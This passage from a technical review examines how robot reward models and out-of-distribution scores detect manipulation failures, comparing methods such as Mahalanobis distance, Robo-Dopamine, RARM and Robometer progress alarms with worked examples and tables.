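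General-purpose image encoders made this measurement too noisy, and training failed. Huey and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the positions of the humanoid's 18 joints from an image, using 9,038 images from successful and unsuccessful rollouts. Two images count as similar if their predicted joint positions are close.

During reinforcement learning, the policy can reach poses that are missing from those images. In an example from Huey and colleagues, the robot falls over but the network still predicts an upright pose. The predicted pose resembles the end of the demonstration, so the falling robot gets a high reward.

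To correct this, they froze the image-processing part of the network and trained an autoencoder on its 2,048-number embeddings of the same images, with a narrow layer of 32 units. They then recorded the mean m and standard deviation s of the reconstruction loss L over those images and defined a confidence score:

c = 1 if L < m, otherwise c = exp(−(L − m)² / (2(2s)²))

A loss two standard deviations above the mean gives a confidence of 0.61, four gives 0.14 and six gives 0.01. The final reward is

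R = c · R_ORCA + w · R_stability

where w is a fixed weight. The stability reward uses the torso's true height in the simulator and subtracts a cost for effort. In the fall example, reconstruction loss rose, confidence dropped, and the scaled reward followed the true reward much more closely.

This is the most direct demonstration that a distance score can catch a reward model's error, but it consists of one trajectory. Huey and colleagues report no training run without the scaling. Their comparisons between ORCA and other frame-matching rewards don't isolate its effect either, because those rewards used the same joint predictor and scaling. The stability reward also falls as the torso drops, so the policy would have had some incentive to stay upright without the confidence score.

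The calibration could also be better, because m and s come from the autoencoder's own training images. New images of familiar poses may have a higher loss than those images and so get too little confidence, which may partly explain why confidence tended to be low on rollouts from partly trained policies.

Multiplying the reward by confidence works for ORCA because its reward is never negative. For a model such as Robo-Dopamine, which returns signed steps, multiplying by a low confidence would turn a correct −0.8 after a drop into a value near 0 and hide the setback. A monitor should also keep the estimate and its confidence separate. A progress estimate of 0.9 with confidence 0.1 has the same product as an estimate of 0.09 with confidence 1, but in the first case the operator should distrust the score, while in the second the robot has made little progress.

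### Features matter more than formulas

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compares distance scores and other kinds of score on features from policies' encoders, using labels that mark task failures rather than novel states. In simulation there were 16 comparisons, covering two accuracy measures on four tasks, each run with a normal camera and with one that shifted during the rollout. The logpZO score was best in 10, RND in 4 and PCA-kmeans in none. The differences were smaller on two real-robot tasks, where logpZO was among the top three methods in 10 of 12 comparisons, PCA-kmeans in 9 and RND in 8. Even choosing the best of the paper's own scores in each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 75%.

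That comparison left out Mahalanobis distance. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared it with RND and logpZO on the same features, from just before the final layer of two VLA policies, X-VLA and π0.5. The tests covered six real-robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task, again with failure labels. The table gives averages over the tasks. Precision–recall area measures how well a score separates failures from successes at all thresholds. Detection-time area is the area under a plot of detection time against precision, with misses counted as 1, so lower is better.

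| Score | Precision–recall area (X-VLA / π0.5) | Detection-time area (X-VLA / π0.5) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 70 min |
| RND | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.35 | 153 min |
| logpZO | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 183 min |

Mahalanobis distance and logpZO have nearly equal averages, but their scores differed on individual tasks. With π0.5, logpZO had a larger area under the precision–recall curve on a task with blocks (0.88 versus 0.73), and Mahalanobis distance had a larger one on a task with a mixer (0.77 versus 0.61). Encoding the training data took most of the 70 minutes for Mahalanobis distance, and computing the means and covariances took only three minutes.

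How Seligmann and colleagues extracted the features mattered much more. Both policies plan a sequence of actions by refining random noise, so the same image can produce different features each time. They avoided this by using one fixed noise vector for every observation. When they instead used random noise from all stages of refinement, RND's area under the precision–recall curve on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

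They also computed a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action sequence and used the largest resulting distance as the score. With one shared mean and covariance, the area for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.98 to 0.74 for X-VLA on the mixer task and from 0.69 to 0.43 for π0.5 on a drawer task.

Even when the noise is fixed, the result can depend on which noise vector is chosen. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the 95% interval for the area under the precision–recall curve over three noise draws ran from 0.41 to 0.82. A reward model that scores a video in a single pass has no such noise, but its features may still depend on a frame's position in the video. If they do, separate statistics for each position could also help there.

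Besides measuring the Mahalanobis distance, VLA-FAIL checks whether successive action plans agree. This second check catches some failures where the features stay close to the training data. The complete monitor added 1 ms to π0.5's 77 ms per inference and 3 ms to X-VLA's 136 ms. Seligmann and colleagues note that both checks can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### Detecting every unfamiliar video

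Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested distance scores against novelty labels in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. Their four-legged robot points a camera at industrial gauges. The test set had 45 videos of successes, 37 of known failures such as a blocked view, and 53 OOD videos with conditions such as glare, shadows or blur. They trained one world model on successes and another on known failures, and classified a video as OOD if its score was above the threshold under both. The table shows the percentage of each group classified correctly, with thresholds at the 90% quantile of the calibration scores.

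| Score | OOD | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Error in predicting the next embedding | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 55 | 81 | 40 |
| Reconstruction error | 49 | 49 | 40 |

Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD video, but Ho and colleagues warn that it tended to overfit the calibration set. They found that inverting the covariance matrix could be unstable, which can cause valid successes that merely look different to count as OOD. If nearly every new video is far from the calibration data, the method can easily detect all the OOD ones.

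Regularising the covariance matrix and reducing the number of dimensions made the score more stable but blurred the difference between normal and OOD videos. The two-feature example shows how regularising can do this, since adding 1 to both variances shrinks the distances from 1 and 4 to 0.89 and 1.79.

The 90% figures for Mahalanobis distance are also doubtful, because no whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 is exactly 90%. With thresholds at the 95% and 100% quantiles, the reported rates were exactly 95% and 100%. These figures look more like the chosen calibration levels than results measured on test videos, so the study gives no reliable false alarm rate for this score. Prediction error has better evidence and does not require inverting a covariance matrix. However, it requires a world model, and each of the two took about 34 hours to train.

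Reconstruction error did badly for a different reason. The encoder, NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, was pretrained to reconstruct video, so it reconstructed even unusual footage with little error. The autoencoder in the humanoid study was trained only on embeddings from that environment, so it had less opportunity to learn to reconstruct unfamiliar images.

### Harmless novelty and invisible accidents

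Distance scores measure how unusual a change is in the chosen features, which need not match its importance for the task. For example, glare can hide the needle when a robot reads a gauge. When a robot puts a cup on a shelf, the same glare may be harmless but produce just as large a distance.

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) computed the Mahalanobis distance for a rice-scooping robot, using 1,056 features of the policy's camera images and the robot's pose. In one trial, a weak policy moved the spoon outside the target bowl and got stuck, and the distance peaked at about 160. The distances for two better policies started near 40 and stayed much lower, but they also peaked near the end of the trial, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. These two policies had similar distances overall,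 yet one transferred 49 grams of rice on average and the other 41.

The choice of layer affects which changes the score can detect. Early layers tend to preserve visual detail, including lighting and camera shake. Later layers depend more on which information was useful for the training targets. Sala Sisó and colleagues see this as an advantage, because distances in a policy's own features should reflect differences that matter for control. But an encoder may also discard a change that never mattered in training but matters in deployment.

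The humanoid study shows that detection can depend heavily on the choice of layer. The network predicted an ordinary upright pose for the falling robot, so a distance computed from the predicted joint positions would probably have been small. But the 2,048-number embedding from an earlier layer differed enough from those of the training images to raise the reconstruction loss.

Some inputs leave out the relevant change. The chip-restocking score uses only 17 numbers, which describe the arm and waist joints and whether each hand is open or closed. If a bag slips out of a hand that stays closed, those numbers may not change. Even when the input includes images, an encoder or score can make little use of them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports that its learned scores sometimes relied on simple robot information, such as whether the gripper was open, rather than on the visual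 features.

A small accident can also be hard to detect in a large embedding because the distance includes ordinary variation from every feature. If 1,056 features were independent and Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar frames would average 1,056, with a standard deviation of about 46. A slipping cup that moved one feature by five standard deviations would add only about 25 to the squared distance, although the change would be obvious in that feature alone. Computing separate distances for different parts of the image might help, for the same reason that separate statistics helped in VLA-FAIL.

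Builders can test for both problems before deployment by recording the same placement under different lighting, then a near-identical movement in which the cup falls. If the change in lighting raises the score more than the fall does, another layer or a different encoder is worth trying.

The distance also depends on which training data it is measured from. Because Robometer trained on many failures, a dropped cup may lie close in feature space to drops from other tasks. Measuring distance only from successful cup demonstrations would make the drop stand out, but the score would measure how unusual the state is for this task rather than how unfamiliar it is to Robometer. Sala Sisó and colleagues found a similar difference with their policies. After retraining, the robot moved into regions that were rare in the human demonstrations but covered by the full training set, which included the robot's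 own rollouts.

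## Reward models trained to recognise failure or missing evidence

A reward model trained on dropped cups may correctly give a dropped cup a low score without flagging it as OOD. Training on failures is useful because OOD scores tend to miss failures that look ordinary, such as a cup on the wrong shelf. Some recent reward models therefore learn from examples of failure, while others withhold credit or return no score when they have too little evidence.

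### Comparing two estimates of progress

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, describe an optional check that needs no examples of failure. Their model estimates the progress between any two states, so it can estimate current progress in two ways. The forward estimate F compares the first frame of the rollout with the current one. The backward estimate B compares an image of the goal with the current one. Tan and colleagues observed that F and B tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in OOD ones, so they turn the gap into a weight w:

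d = |B − F| / m,  w = exp(−αd²)

Here m is the mean of F and B, and α sets the sensitivity. The model keeps a running progress value Φ and updates it by

Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + (w/2)(m − Φₜ₋₁ + Δ)

where Δ is a separate estimate of the change since the previous frame.

Suppose Φ was 0.50 at the previous frame, Δ is 0.10 and α is 1. If F is 0.58 and B is 0.62, the weight is 0.996 and Φ rises to 0.60. If F is 0.90 and B is 0.30, the mean is the same, but the weight falls to 0.37 and Φ rises only to 0.54.

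Dividing the gap by mean progress makes the check strictest early in the task, where Tan and colleagues consider precise guidance most important. With α at 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.37 when mean progress is 0.1, but 0.99 when it is 0.9. To catch false successes, the check needs to be strict when estimated progress is high. A cup released too early might well score around 0.9, so a monitor should probably use the undivided gap.

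Both estimates also come from the same network, so they can agree on a wrong answer, as ensemble members can.

### Teaching failure with edited images

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) averages the forward, backward and step-by-step estimates with equal weights and leaves out the consistency check. Its model instead learns what failure looks like from edited images. Xu, Jin and colleagues take successful episodes from simulators and real robots and use an image-editing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, to change the scene while keeping the robot's pose the same. Each edited episode contains one of eight kinds of change.

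| Edits that make the state invalid | Harmless edits |
|---|---|
| The gripper holds or approaches the wrong object | Something partly blocks the view |
| The gripper closes on nothing | The background changes slightly |
| The gripper still holds an object it should have released | Irrelevant objects appear or disappear |
| A different object replaces the target | An irrelevant object changes colour |

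Invalid edits begin only at a suitable phase of the episode, because an empty grasp means little before the arm nears the cup. In grasping tasks, they begin at least 18% of the way through.

In an episode of T frames, numbered from 0, frame i then gets the progress value g = i/(T − 1). A harmless edit of that frame keeps the value g, and an invalid edit gets −g. An edit that shows an empty grasp 60% of the way through the original episode therefore gets −0.6.

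The model learns to predict a signed hop between two states with values p before and q after:

- H = (q − p)/(1 − p) if q is higher than p
- H = (q − p)/(p − L) if q is lower than p
- H = 0 if they are equal

L is the lowest possible value, which is 0 if both states are valid and −1 if either is invalid. The hop is the change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction.

| Transition | Before | After | Calculation | Hop |
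|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2/0.4 | +0.50 |
| Harmless change at the same phase | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0 |
| Loss of progress, state still valid | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3/0.6 | −0.50 |
| Valid to invalid at the same phase | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2/1.6 | −0.75 |
| Recovery at the same phase | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2/1.6 | +0.75 |

There are no labels during a rollout, so the model must infer whether the current state is valid. It predicts the hop from the first frame, whose value is 0, to the current frame, and treats the current state as invalid if the hop is negative. It then converts its three hops back into progress values, using L = −1 for hops involving an invalid state, and averages those values.

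The sign of the hop from the start determines whether the model treats a state as valid. Suppose valid progress was 0.6 and the gripper then comes up empty. With perfect predictions, the hops are −0.6 from the start, −0.8 from the goal and −0.75 from the previous state, and all three convert to −0.6. If the model wrongly predicts +0.05 for the hop from the start but gets the other two right, it treats the state as valid, sets L to 0, and converts the hops to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15. The average is 0.13, so the score still falls sharply but stays positive and no longer marks a failure. Such sign errors are most likely early in the task, when the targets for invalid states are close to zero. At 18% progress, for example, the target is only −0.18.

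### What a negative score means

Xu and colleagues call their model "OOD-aware", but they write that the states it marks with negative values represent "task-invalid execution rather than arbitrary difficulty or visual novelty". The model learns to give a new background a hop of zero. A zero means that two states have the same progress, not that the model is uncertain. The edited failures are part of the model's training data, so similar failures are no longer OOD for this reward model, though they may still be OOD for the policy.

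A rollout can still succeed after a negative score. The training pairs include recoveries, and an ideal score would become positive again after a successful second grasp.

The data covers a narrow range of failures. Invalid edits exist only for grasping and placing. Tasks such as opening drawers, pressing switches and pushing objects have only harmless edits, so the data contains nothing like the wrong-drawer failures that Robometer rewarded. Keeping the robot's pose fixed also rules out failures in which the arm moves differently, such as collisions or hesitation. The edits also don't include a cup lying on its side after a fall.

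### How well Robo-Dopamine 2.0 orders states and trains policies

Xu and colleagues measured ordering by adding up the predicted hops along each trajectory and computing a rank correlation with the reference order. Without earlier frames as context, the new model averaged 0.967 over five groups of trajectories, compared with 0.958 for its predecessor. The correlation rose from 0.951 to 0.985 on edited failures but fell from 0.939 to 0.906 on harmless edits, which the model should ignore. The two models differ in more than their failure data, so the edits may not fully explain these differences.

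Adding grids of earlier frames raised the new model's average to 0.986 and its correlation on harmless edits to 0.958. This second gain may be partly an artefact, because the grids for edited episodes come from the original successful episode and stop at the matching moment, which gives the model a strong hint about the correct progress. In a real rollout, the grids come from the rollout itself and may contain the failure.

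A rank correlation can't be used to test the sign rule, because adding 1 to every score would remove all the negative values without changing the order. In a separate, more relevant test on 60 episodes, the model classified task completion with 96.1% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Xu and colleagues give no recall or false alarm rate for the sign rule during rollouts.

The model also served as a reward for reinforcement learning, with and without the edited examples and the history grids. The simulation results are averages over three tasks. On the real robot, each of the 20 trials consisted of four attempts to insert a block.

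| Reward | Success in simulation | Insertions, of 80 | All four insertions, of 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only, with longer training | 85.8% | 48 | 8 |
| Plus reward model with neither addition | 72.2% | 46 | 7 |
| Plus history grids | 75.1% | 67 | 13 |
| Plus edited examples | 80.6% | 50 | 9 |
| Plus both | 86.8% | 71 | 15 |

The success-only policy trained for 1,000 epochs in simulation and 300 episodes on the robot, while the others trained for 300 epochs and 200 episodes. The full model roughly matched it in simulation with less than a third of the training. The edited examples clearly helped in simulation, but on the real robot they added only four insertions in 80, whether or not the model had history. That difference could easily be chance, because Xu and colleagues trained each configuration only once. History added 21 insertions with or without the edited examples,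 probably because each insertion looks much like the one before.

### Withholding credit

A reward model can also avoid giving false credit without training on failures. *RARM* compares the rollout with a single successful demonstration of the task. It cuts both into clips of five frames and finds the demonstration clip that best matches the latest rollout clip. If that clip lies 60% of the way through the demonstration, the candidate progress is 0.6. Progress rises to this value only if the match is strong enough and the value is higher than the current progress. Otherwise progress stays the same and the policy gets no reward.

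The required match score differs between clips because distinctive movements score higher than slow, uneventful ones. *RARM* therefore matches the demonstration against itself once before training and sets each clip's threshold 0.5 below its best score. Clips with best scores of 4.0 and 2.5 would have thresholds of 3.5 and 2.0, so a rollout clip scoring 3.0 would pass only the second.

This gate tests whether a rollout looks like a particular demonstration, not whether a state is unfamiliar to the reward model. The matching network was trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data, so every robot scene is somewhat unlike its training data. A weak match could mean that the rollout failed, or that it used a valid strategy the demonstration does not use.

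The clearest evidence for the gate comes from one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. With the gate, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt received about 1.89 times as much, a worse ratio than any of the four other reward models in the comparison produced (0.82 to 0.97). The ungated matches were evidently unreliable, and the gate removed most of the false credit. However, a gate that was too strict hurt policy training because it rejected real progress.

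On a real two-armed robot, 90 training rollouts with RARM raised success at folding clothes from 2 to 25 of 30 trials. The same training raised it to 9 with Robometer and to 7 with a reward for success alone. These large differences are not evidence for the gate in particular, because RARM and Robometer differ in many other ways.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into K stages and add progress within the current stage. With four stages counted from 0, a state halfway through stage 2 gets 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Three checks can limit this reward:

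- In grasping tasks, a small network must recognise a stable grasp in the image before the stage can advance past grasping.
- If an autoencoder reconstructs the recent frames badly, the stage resets to 0.
- If the Mahalanobis distance from the expert demonstrations exceeds a threshold, progress within the stage becomes 0.

Below that threshold, the model blends its own progress estimate p with the progress of the nearest expert state, n:

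gp + (1 − g)n, with g = 1/(1 + exp(κd))

where d is the distance and κ is a positive constant. Yang and colleagues intend the model to rely mainly on p near the expert data. As written, though, g cannot exceed 0.5, because d is never negative. The nearest expert state always has at least half the weight.

The grasp check has the best evidence. When Yang and colleagues removed it from two simulated tasks, the reward moved to the next stage before the gripper held the object securely. Policies often learned to move an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. The check is specific to this error, so a firm grasp on the wrong cup would presumably pass. Yang and colleagues did not remove either of the two OOD checks in their ablations, so the contribution of those checks is unknown.

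### Declining to answer

These models must all return a number, but *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of answering "N/A". The model receives one image of the current state and a demonstration of the task, given as key images or written steps. It first finds the most similar step in the demonstration, then estimates whether the current state comes before or after it. If the demonstration and the image do not fit together, the correct answer is N/A rather than a percentage.

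Zhang and colleagues built their unanswerable test cases by changing only the demonstration or only the image. For example, the demonstration might show a cup being moved while the image shows a bowl in its place. This differs from a view in which the cup is hidden, which none of the 27 evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K could report. A model trained or tested on mismatches may not answer N/A when the camera misses the outcome.

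An N/A response is useful only if it is rare on answerable images, and a change of camera viewpoint can make it much more common. With image demonstrations, the trained model wrongly answered N/A on 0.1% of answerable images from the same viewpoint as the demonstration, but on 11.7% from a different viewpoint. For Intern3.5-VL-38B, a general-purpose model more than ten times as large, the rate rose from 0.5% to 51.3%. GPT-5's rose only from 0% to 1.8%. If N/A triggers an alarm, an operator who moves the camera may get many false alarms even though the task is going well.

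A monitor has to interpret these outputs differently. Suppose a cup falls after progress has reached 0.6 and the model's check works as intended.

| Model | Output after the fall | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine with the consistency check | Stays near 0.6 | The robot is standing still |
| RARM | Stays at 0.6, with no further reward | The robot is standing still or using another strategy |
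| Stage-transition model | Falls to the first stage or to the start of the current one | Harmless new lighting |
| ProgressLM | N/A | A new camera viewpoint |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | Negative | An invalid state that the policy will soon correct |

Holding the score steady makes sense during policy training because the policy then gets no reward for the fall. During monitoring, however, a steady score hides the event, so a monitor built on Robo-Dopamine or RARM should also record the consistency weight or the match score. Deciding when a stalled or falling progress estimate should trigger an alarm is a separate problem.

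### What failure data adds

Image edits show a failed state, but not the movement that led to it. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead causes failures in a physics simulator. It divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbs one of these stages. Turning off collision avoidance causes collisions, shifting the grasp target causes missed grasps, and random rotations while the arm carries an object make the object fall. Automatic checks discard episodes where the disturbance did not cause the intended failure, such as when a shifted grasp still picks up the object. With other simulated data and real-robot recordings, the full training set contains 26,579 episodes.

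With this data, the model's average error in predicting progress was 0.081, compared with 0.131 without any failed episodes, so including failures cut the error by over a third. The 0.081 average includes a much higher error on real-robot recordings (0.259) than on the three simulated sources (0.044 to 0.081).

The labels may also delay warnings. When an object falls, the target score peaks at that moment and then declines gradually. Even if a model predicted these labels perfectly, its score would drop below a low threshold only some time after the fall.

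The model also helped train policies on a real robot. Adding its score to the usual reward raised success from 6 to 8 of 10 trials at stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, these gains are only suggestive.

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected unstaged failures by running the VLA policy π0.5 in two simulators. Of the 124,354 rollouts kept, 85,969 failed. A general-purpose model annotated 29,500 of them using 36 types of failure, and also marked progress, unmet conditions and recoveries. Its failure labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

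Their progress labels count completed steps that remain valid. For example, handing over a block has four equally weighted phases: picking it up, presenting it, transferring it and placing it. If the robot has finished the first two and half of the transfer, progress is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Losing the object can undo completed steps. In one rollout, a microphone falls after the handover and the label drops from 1 to 0 within 40 frames. This rapid drop is better suited to monitoring than a gradual decline.

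Zhao and colleagues trained one model to predict only progress and final success, and another to predict the failure annotations as well. Both models trained on failed rollouts. Adding the failure annotations did not improve the predictions of progress or final success. The progress error was 0.086 without them and 0.096 with them, and both models had an AUROC of about 0.995 for final success.

The annotations appeared to help in reinforcement learning. The reward drops by up to 0.025 the first time the model confidently predicts a given failure type at two checks in a row, and a little more if the rollout ends with conditions unmet. The table shows average success over five tasks, with 100 test scenes each.

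| Reward used to train the policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, minus failure penalties | 50.6% |
| Predicted success only, from a model with more training data | 38.6% |

The last of these reward models was the most accurate at judging final success, with an AUROC of 0.997, yet it hardly improved the policy. Knowing that a rollout failed seems less useful for training than knowing what went wrong and when. But policy training used a single random seed, and two of the five tasks accounted for most of the improvement, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

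### Kinds of failure absent from training

The main doubt about this training is whether models learn to recognise failure in general or only the kinds they were trained on. A direct test would leave one kind of failure, such as drops, out of training and measure how well the model recognises it. Neither Robo-Dopamine 2.0 nor RoboFailAtlas includes such a test. Both split their data by episode, so the kinds of failure in the test set also occur in training. DenseReward's ablation removes all failures at once, so it can't show what happens when only one kind is missing.

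The closest evidence shows that a reward model's low error on its own synthetic failures is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues ran the published DenseReward model on their own test set, where the failures came from the π0.5 policy's own attempts. Its AUROC for final success was 0.64, and its progress error was 0.336, about four times the error in DenseReward's own evaluation. Robometer, whose training data include many failed robot attempts, had an AUROC of 0.75. Two versions of RoboReward, which learned from swapped instructions and shortened videos, had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. The simulator, tasks and progress labels were also new to these models, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to unfamiliar kinds of failure.

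Results on new tasks are better. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 4,739 rollouts of 10 tasks and tested it on all 50. Its AUROC for final success was 0.975, compared with 0.991 for a model trained on the same number of rollouts spread over all 50 tasks. Its progress error was 0.120 on the 10 training tasks and 0.176 overall, which implies about 0.19 on the 40 new ones if every task counts equally. Recognition of success and failure therefore carried over well to new tasks with the same policy and simulator. But missed grasps and drops happen in most tasks, so the model had probably seen many of the same kinds of failure in training.

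Even among known failure types, the full model seems to do worse on rare ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 for failure types when every prediction counted equally, but 0.81 when every type counted equally. A type with no examples would presumably be harder still.

The stage-transition model provides slight evidence to the contrary. For their real-robot test, Yang and colleagues collected only successful demonstrations for training, then ran the model on several videos of failures, including a dropped object. Its reward stayed low, while two older reward models continued to give credit. Its training included successful videos played backwards, but no real drops. A method that checks for departures from success should behave this way, but a few example curves are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

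The missing test would be fairly easy to run with DenseReward's data. One could train a new model without the 2,295 simulated drops, keeping the collisions and missed grasps, and measure its error on drops. If that error were close to the full model's, the new model would have learned something general from the other failures. If it were close to the error of the model trained without failures, the new model would have learned little beyond the specific failures it had seen. Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to use a distance score alongside a trained failure output. When a state is far from all of the model's training data, the absence of a predicted failure is weak evidence that the task is going well.

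## Flagging failure from drops and stalls in predicted progress

A monitor can also use a reward model for its original purpose, measuring the robot's progress. It flags a failure when predicted progress falls or stops rising for long enough. This requires only a rule for interpreting predicted progress over time, not an ensemble, distance score or failure labels.

### What a progress alarm detects

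A progress alarm responds to the consequences of trouble, so it can catch routine failures that OOD detectors miss, without being triggered by harmless novelty. If the robot misses a grasp in a familiar setup, predicted progress stalls even though the inputs look normal to an OOD detector. New lighting may raise an OOD score sharply, but predicted progress climbs as usual if the cup still moves steadily towards the shelf.

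Flagging failure from drops and stalls relies entirely on the predicted progress score, so it works best in states that are unlike the policy's training data but similar enough to the reward model's.

A separate progress signal is useful for detecting stalls. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) deals with robots that get stuck when switching from one learned skill to the next. Detectors based on prediction error do worse than chance on these stalls, because the next image of a motionless robot is easy to predict. The paper's alarm fires when the slope of predicted progress over eight samples stays abnormal for three samples in a row. It has a true positive rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 7%, at a threshold chosen on recorded rollouts.

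Agia also argues that a policy in an unfamiliar setting can fail without behaving erratically, so he pairs a check for erratic actions with a vision-language model that monitors the video for progress. The prompt includes the elapsed time and the time limit because the model can otherwise misclassify a slow robot as failing.

### How Robometer produces a score to monitor

Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model with three added outputs. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues insert a special token after each video frame, and small networks take the model's internal state at that token as input. One returns a probability distribution over ten progress bins, and the mean of that distribution is the progress estimate. Another returns the probability that the task is complete. When the model receives two videos, a third output gives the probability that one shows the task done better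 than the other.

The estimate at each frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so a monitor can compute it during the rollout.

Robometer receives only a sample of the frames so far, always including the first and the current one. If it uses eight frames, as in its training videos, to cover the first 35 seconds, the frames are five seconds apart. The sample may miss a brief slip, but it should still include the cup lying on the table afterwards.

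Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues slide a window over the progress estimates and compute the ordinary correlation between progress and time. They flag a failure the first time this correlation falls below −0.5. Their examples use windows of five estimates, except for one case of spilling, which uses nine.

This rule ignores the size of a change. The estimates 0.620, 0.619, 0.618, 0.617 and 0.616 have a correlation of −1 with time and would raise a flag. This sensitivity to small changes also lets the rule catch stalls. If the estimate fluctuates at random around a constant level, about 20% of five-estimate windows have a correlation below −0.5, so a stalled rollout soon raises a flag. A slow phase of a successful rollout might also raise one.

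### Failure detection on a Franka arm

The test data were 100 rollouts of seven tasks on a Franka arm, in scenes absent from Robometer's training data. Seventy rollouts failed, about half from irreversible events such as drops and spills and the rest from lack of progress. The rates in the table are averages over the seven tasks. Token uncertainty is the entropy of a VLA policy's output tokens, and VLAC is a reward model that predicts changes in progress.

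| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| VLAC | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Robometer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Robometer was the best of the five, but it still flagged 30% of successes as failures. On towel folding it was barely better than chance, flagging 54% of failures and 44% of successes.

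Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues rank the monitors by F1 score, and Robometer averages 0.81. That figure is hard to interpret, because flagging all 100 rollouts would give an F1 of about 0.82. Some other F1 scores are inconsistent with the rates in the table. For example, token uncertainty gets 0.48 even though it catches no failures, which should make its F1 0.

The rates also may not show how well the rule would work as a live alarm. A rollout counts as a success if Robometer's success output reaches 0.5, even if the progress rule has flagged it. A later prediction of success could therefore cancel a flag that would already have interrupted an operator.

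### Two windows in Reward-DAgger

Reward-DAgger uses Robometer's progress estimate, φ, to decide when a human should take over. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık check a short window for drops and a long window for stalls. In each window, they compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the estimates and time, which uses the estimates' ranks rather than their values. ρ is +1 if progress always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it has no trend.

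- Drop gate: ρ over the last L_s steps is below τ_s, and Δ ≥ δ_min
- Stall gate: ρ over the last L_l steps is below τ_l

Here Δ is the highest estimate in the short window minus the current one. Either gate can hand control to the human, but only once its window is full. With a five-step window, a correlation threshold of −0.9 and a minimum drop of 0.05, the drop gate behaves as follows.

| Last five estimates | ρ | Δ | Does the gate fire? |
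|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41 | −1 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 0.620, 0.619, 0.618, 0.617, 0.616 | −1 | 0.004 | No, the fall is too small |
| 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.41 | 0 | 0.21 | No, most of the window is rising |

The minimum drop prevents the false alarm that Robometer's own rule would raise on the second row. In the third row, predicted progress falls as much as in the first, but the gate raises no alarm because it uses correlation and the fall happens in one step.

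### What the deployed setting can catch

For all their policy-training experiments, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık used one setting:

(L_s, τ_s, δ_min, L_l, τ_l) = (75, −0.9, 0.05, 225, 0.0)

The simulated robot takes 20 control steps per second, so the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. The physical robot takes 15 per second, so the windows last 5 and 15 seconds if their lengths are still measured in control steps. Robometer scores only every fourth step on the physical robot, so if the window lengths were measured in scores instead, the long window would fill the whole 60-second episode.

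An idealised sudden drop shows how the two gates divide the work. Suppose progress climbs steadily, falls below every earlier estimate in the window, then climbs steadily again without regaining its old level. If q is the share of the window since the drop, then for a long window

ρ ≈ 1 − 6q(1 − q)

ρ is lowest at q = ½, where it is −0.5, so the drop gate never fires, however large the drop. To fire, that gate needs the estimate to fall for most of 3.75 seconds. The stall gate fires when ρ turns negative, at q ≈ 0.21, which in simulation is about 2.4 seconds after the drop if the long window is already full. The stall gate, rather than the drop gate, may therefore catch many dropped objects.

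A true stall takes much longer to detect. When predicted progress climbs and then levels off, the correlation stays positive until the climb has almost left the window. A robot that stops making progress would go unflagged for roughly 11 seconds in simulation and 15 on the physical arm, unless its predicted progress drifts down. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that repeated missed grasps may continue for several seconds and call their method "reactive rather than preemptive". They consider it poorly suited to high-risk settings and to failures that are hard to undo.

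### Accuracy and trigger times in simulation

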